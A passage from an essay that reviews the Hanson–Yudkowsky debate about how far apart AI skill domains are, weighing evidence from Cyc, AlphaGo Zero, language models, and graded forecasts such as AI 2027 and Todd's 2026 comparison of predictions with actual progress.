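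| Would improvements to one AI system help others? | Hanson, who thought so | Domain distance, and whether one project can pull ahead |
| Would progress depend heavily on computing power? | Hanson, who thought so | Overall speed |

The reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead overall, but that total doesn't show who was right about domain distance, because most of the questions concern something else.

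Computing power is the clearest example. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as clever as a human's could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even a 1996 one. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power researchers used for training runs doubled about every six months, a 65,000-fold increase. Yudkowsky later blamed this growth on the limits of researchers, who hadn't found better methods. One reader of the review suspected that today's research papers would have helped scientists in 2008 more than today's chips. Either way, needing more hardware slows progress in every domain, so it doesn't show how far apart the domains are.

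Yudkowsky expected AI designs to differ so much that an improvement to one would be of little use to the others. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they do in most technologies, and they did. An improvement to the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, can now help with speech, images and text. Hanson was right about this, but the result also supports Yudkowsky's wider view, because an engineer has to change very little to move the same design from one of these domains to another.

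Readers disputed the verdict on sharing what AI systems have learned. One thought it should have gone to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train each new model from scratch instead of reusing the old one. Others pointed out that averaging two models' weights can combine their skills, though this generally works only if both models started from the same weights. Models can also learn from text that other models write, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

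### Why Cyc failed

Cyc's builders entered facts by hand. They might connect "Bob" to "engineer" with a link labelled "works as", and a separate program would draw conclusions from millions of such links. Hanson admired the project and thought that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Cyc's creator, Doug Lenat, believed, serious AI projects would import Cyc's database.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing. He proposed replacing all its English names with meaningless symbols and seeing what it could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play just as well after this change, but he expected Cyc to keep only some simple mathematics and logic.

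Today's leading AI systems don't use Cyc's database. They also don't start with anything like a dictionary, as a book excerpt about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton explains (Fortune, 2026). In a 2018 lecture, Hinton said that language systems worked much better when people gave them "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever". Such systems acquire a lot of linguistic knowledge through training.

This is good evidence that engineers don't have to build each domain's knowledge by hand, but not that a system can do without the knowledge. Language models learn from a considerable fraction of everything people have written, and Google's 2023 paper on PaLM 2 credited 18 people for the data section, more than for the architecture. Moving between domains turned out to require little change in design, but it may still require a lot of extra knowledge.

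One reader thought the review misrepresented Hanson by making him sound too much like a believer in scale. The reader argued that Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc showed he expected each skill to need its own engineering, in which case deep learning should have failed. Hanson's post on Cyc gives this argument some support, because in it he found it reasonable that people would have to enter knowledge by hand until AI could learn for itself. But in 2011 he also credited recent AI successes to cheaper hardware and large amounts of data. Someone who had read only his remark about entering knowledge by hand would have been more astonished by GPT-3 than someone who had read only his remark about hardware and data.

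### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky considered this strong support for his side. People had built up Go tactics over centuries, and the program did better by ignoring them. As he understood Hanson, such accumulated knowledge was supposed to keep AI from improving quickly in many domains at once. He also argued that when general-looking components excel in one narrow area, a future system could use similar components to become expert in many.

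Hanson thought AlphaGo Zero was very weak evidence against his view, which had always allowed for narrow tools that improve quickly without much knowledge. He accepted that the program's components looked useful beyond Go, but questioned how close they came to the generality needed for human-level ability at a wide range of tasks. To learn much about that, he would need to see a broad set of skills.

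Hanson's reply was reasonable, because Go has fixed rules and no hidden information, and a computer can play millions of games for practice. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a game with hidden information and far more complicated situations, started by imitating human players. When DeepMind extended the Go method to chess, Yudkowsky could cite how little of the design had to change, while Hanson could cite the fact that the program still had to train separately for each game.

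The argument produced a test that one side accepted before the results were in, which was rare in this dispute. A reader who leaned towards Hanson named two findings that would shift them towards Yudkowsky: a fairly confident scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson agreed that this was the most relevant kind of evidence.

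### Language models and the case for breadth

Language models have come close to meeting the second condition. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 but nearly the same design. Both learned mainly by predicting the next piece of text, yet GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple programs. Hanson's picture of intelligence as a large collection of separately developed tools gave little reason to expect this.

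His defenders reply, first, that the complexity may have moved from the network's design into everything around it. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many small changes, and developers have since added large collections of practice tasks and software for using tools. Second, they compare the mind to a toolbox. A carpenter can make a wardrobe and much else with a few dozen tools, without needing a separate tool for building wardrobes. A language model could likewise contain thousands of narrow modules and still be broadly capable.

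Intelligence could still be modular if one training run can produce thousands of modules. But then engineers wouldn't have to invent the modules one by one, so a modular mind could improve quickly. That would weaken the forecast of slow progress that people drew from modularity.

Yudkowsky has said that he underestimated breadth too. In a written exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn in September 2021, he said that in the 2010s deep learning "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than he had argued to Hanson. In another discussion from the same period, he said that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own view was. His error was about domain distance, and the evidence had moved him towards shorter distances than he originally defended.

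One fairly clear prediction in the debate came from Yudkowsky, who doubted that anyone could build an AI with roughly human ability at biology research unless it could also learn many other jobs. So far, the systems that come closest to doing a professional's work are general language models, and the same models write software, answer medical questions and summarise contracts. This fits his prediction, though AI has yet to take over a biologist's whole job. The same pattern would also appear if companies simply found it cheaper to train one model on everything.

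### Breadth without one project leaping ahead

Yudkowsky's view fits less well with how this breadth arrived. He estimated that about ten insights separated existing AI from superhuman AI, and thought that perhaps only one or two really mattered. On this view, a small team could find the missing insight and leave everyone else behind, and his own institute hoped at the time to build a self-improving AI. One defender of his view later suggested that developers might "just get all the capabilities at once", with few useful products along the way.

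General ability grew over several years, at several companies, through ever larger training runs, and there were many useful products along the way. The leading companies have stayed closer together than people who expect a fast takeoff predicted. The *AI 2027* scenario had rivals three to nine months behind the leader in late 2025. The forecasters' assessment, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), put the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months.

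Short distances between domains may have helped keep the AI race close, because many companies want to copy a method that is valuable in many domains.

None of this rules out a late jump. Yudkowsky expected steady progress for some time before a break, and he hasn't become less worried. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (September 2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien write that Anthropic had "stumbled upon" nation-state-level hacking ability. If the distances between domains are short, we would expect dangerous skills to arrive this way, without anyone aiming for them. But rival companies soon had similar models, so this case doesn't support the idea of one project leaving the others behind.

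Hanson still held his view in 2019, after GPT-2 but before GPT-3, when he told AI Impacts that most of the value in minds probably lies in their many specific tools. In 2023, the reviewer put Hanson's probability of an AI catastrophe at under 1%, while a reader recalled that Hanson had given about 30% for human extinction within a year of human-level AI. The figures may reflect different definitions of catastrophe, since Hanson is more willing than Yudkowsky to regard a future run by AI as good. Neither figure shows how far apart he now thinks domains are.

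### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to grade, because its forecasters attached dates and numbers to much of what they expected. They later compared actual and predicted progress on each measure. For example, they expected the best score on the coding test SWE-Bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

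A February 2026 assessment put overall progress at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. That figure depended on how the measures were combined. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and counting every prediction equally would have given an average of 75% or a median of 84%. The result for coding time horizons also depended on which trajectory was used for comparison. Progress was at 104% of the pace of one *AI 2027* trajectory, but only 66% of the pace of the one on the original graph, which contained an error.

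By August, AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, though the forecasters suspected they had chosen a poor survey to measure it. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and saw no sign that it had. Their prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the seven months they found.

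Almost all of these measures test overall speed. The scenario's boldest claim about domain distance is that an AI that masters AI research will soon master everything else. This can't be tested yet, but two smaller predictions are more informative. The forecasters expected training in coding and web browsing to also make a model good at hacking, and it did. They also expected the leading model of late 2025 to be "great at helping with AI research", but by their own assessment, AI was helping a lot with coding and much less with the other parts of that research. Coding turned out to be close to hacking but further from the rest of AI research than the forecasters expected.

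AI progress ran behind the scenario for most of 2026. In November, however, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up AI progress by more than the scenario had predicted for that date, although they had earlier found this speed-up to be one of the measures furthest behind schedule. A percentage of the predicted pace can therefore go out of date quickly if progress accelerates.

The new evidence also covers only a limited kind of work. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), METR relied on an internal Anthropic index that combines many tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable results. Scores on the index had been rising almost twice as fast as before, though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast under other assumptions about how hard the tests were. Someone who expects short distances between domains would predict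 a similar acceleration in work that is hard to check, but the index can't show whether that has happened.

### Todd's scores for forecasters

Forecasters outside this debate have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and expecting what they promised within six months to take 6 to 18 months would have been a good forecast.

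| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
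| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

The forecasts were furthest off in maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and closest on the economy. If forecasters had only misjudged the overall speed of AI, one might expect errors of a similar size in every row, so the pattern is some evidence for uneven progress, and therefore for longer distances between domains. The evidence is weak because companies can take years to adopt a technology that already works, and because the rows use different units. Todd says he learned that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so scores that have barely moved for years can suddenly seem to rise fast.

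One of Todd's own errors is more directly about domain distance. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having truly new ideas. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for such a result was about 2054. The gap between answering very hard questions and doing original mathematics was much smaller than nearly everyone had thought.

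Other forecasts suggest that progress has been slower where success depends on people. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo evaluates a scenario he wrote in 2021. He has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. By contrast, *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) describes a METR researcher's forecasts for software engineering, which already seemed far too cautious a month later. A gap between AI's progress in writing code and in changing people's minds would be consistent with a long distance between engineering and psychology, but people may also have used AI for propaganda less than Kokotajlo expected.

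Researchers have only rough ways of measuring AI progress at messy work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes simulated vending-machine businesses, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting human-level AI.

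### Hindsight and loose wording

Many of the older predictions, such as Yudkowsky's claim that only a few insights were missing, are too vague to score. The reviewer thought this claim could be read in two ways. If Yudkowsky meant that progress would come from a handful of breakthroughs, the many small improvements behind GPT-4 count against him. If he meant that a simple design would work in many domains, language models count strongly in his favour. Yudkowsky also remembers telling Hanson that people can design cars without a car-design region in their brains. That would have been a good statement of the case for short distances between domains, but the reviewer searched the collection and couldn't find it.

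The verdict on the same forecasts also depends on when they are reviewed, because the AI system that seems most important changes. On whether AI would need accumulated human knowledge, someone writing in late 2017 would have thought first of AlphaGo Zero and sided with Yudkowsky. By 2023, the obvious example was GPT-4, which had learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

Recent forecasts have numbers and dates, which removes much of this problem, but their errors aren't independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. It did, so forecasts of maths scores, coding scores and revenue were all too low. Because these errors share a cause, a dozen of them are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve. Anyone who is always optimistic about AI will also look skilful, at least until progress slows.

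A forecast of the delay between two domains would depend less on the overall pace of AI progress. Someone could predict, for instance, that AI will manage a shop as well as an experienced manager within a year of replacing a company's programmers, or that it will take at least five years. If AI progress as a whole were faster or slower than expected, both dates would move, but we could still tell from their order and the rough size of the gap who had judged the distance better. Hardly any of the predictions scored so far take this form.
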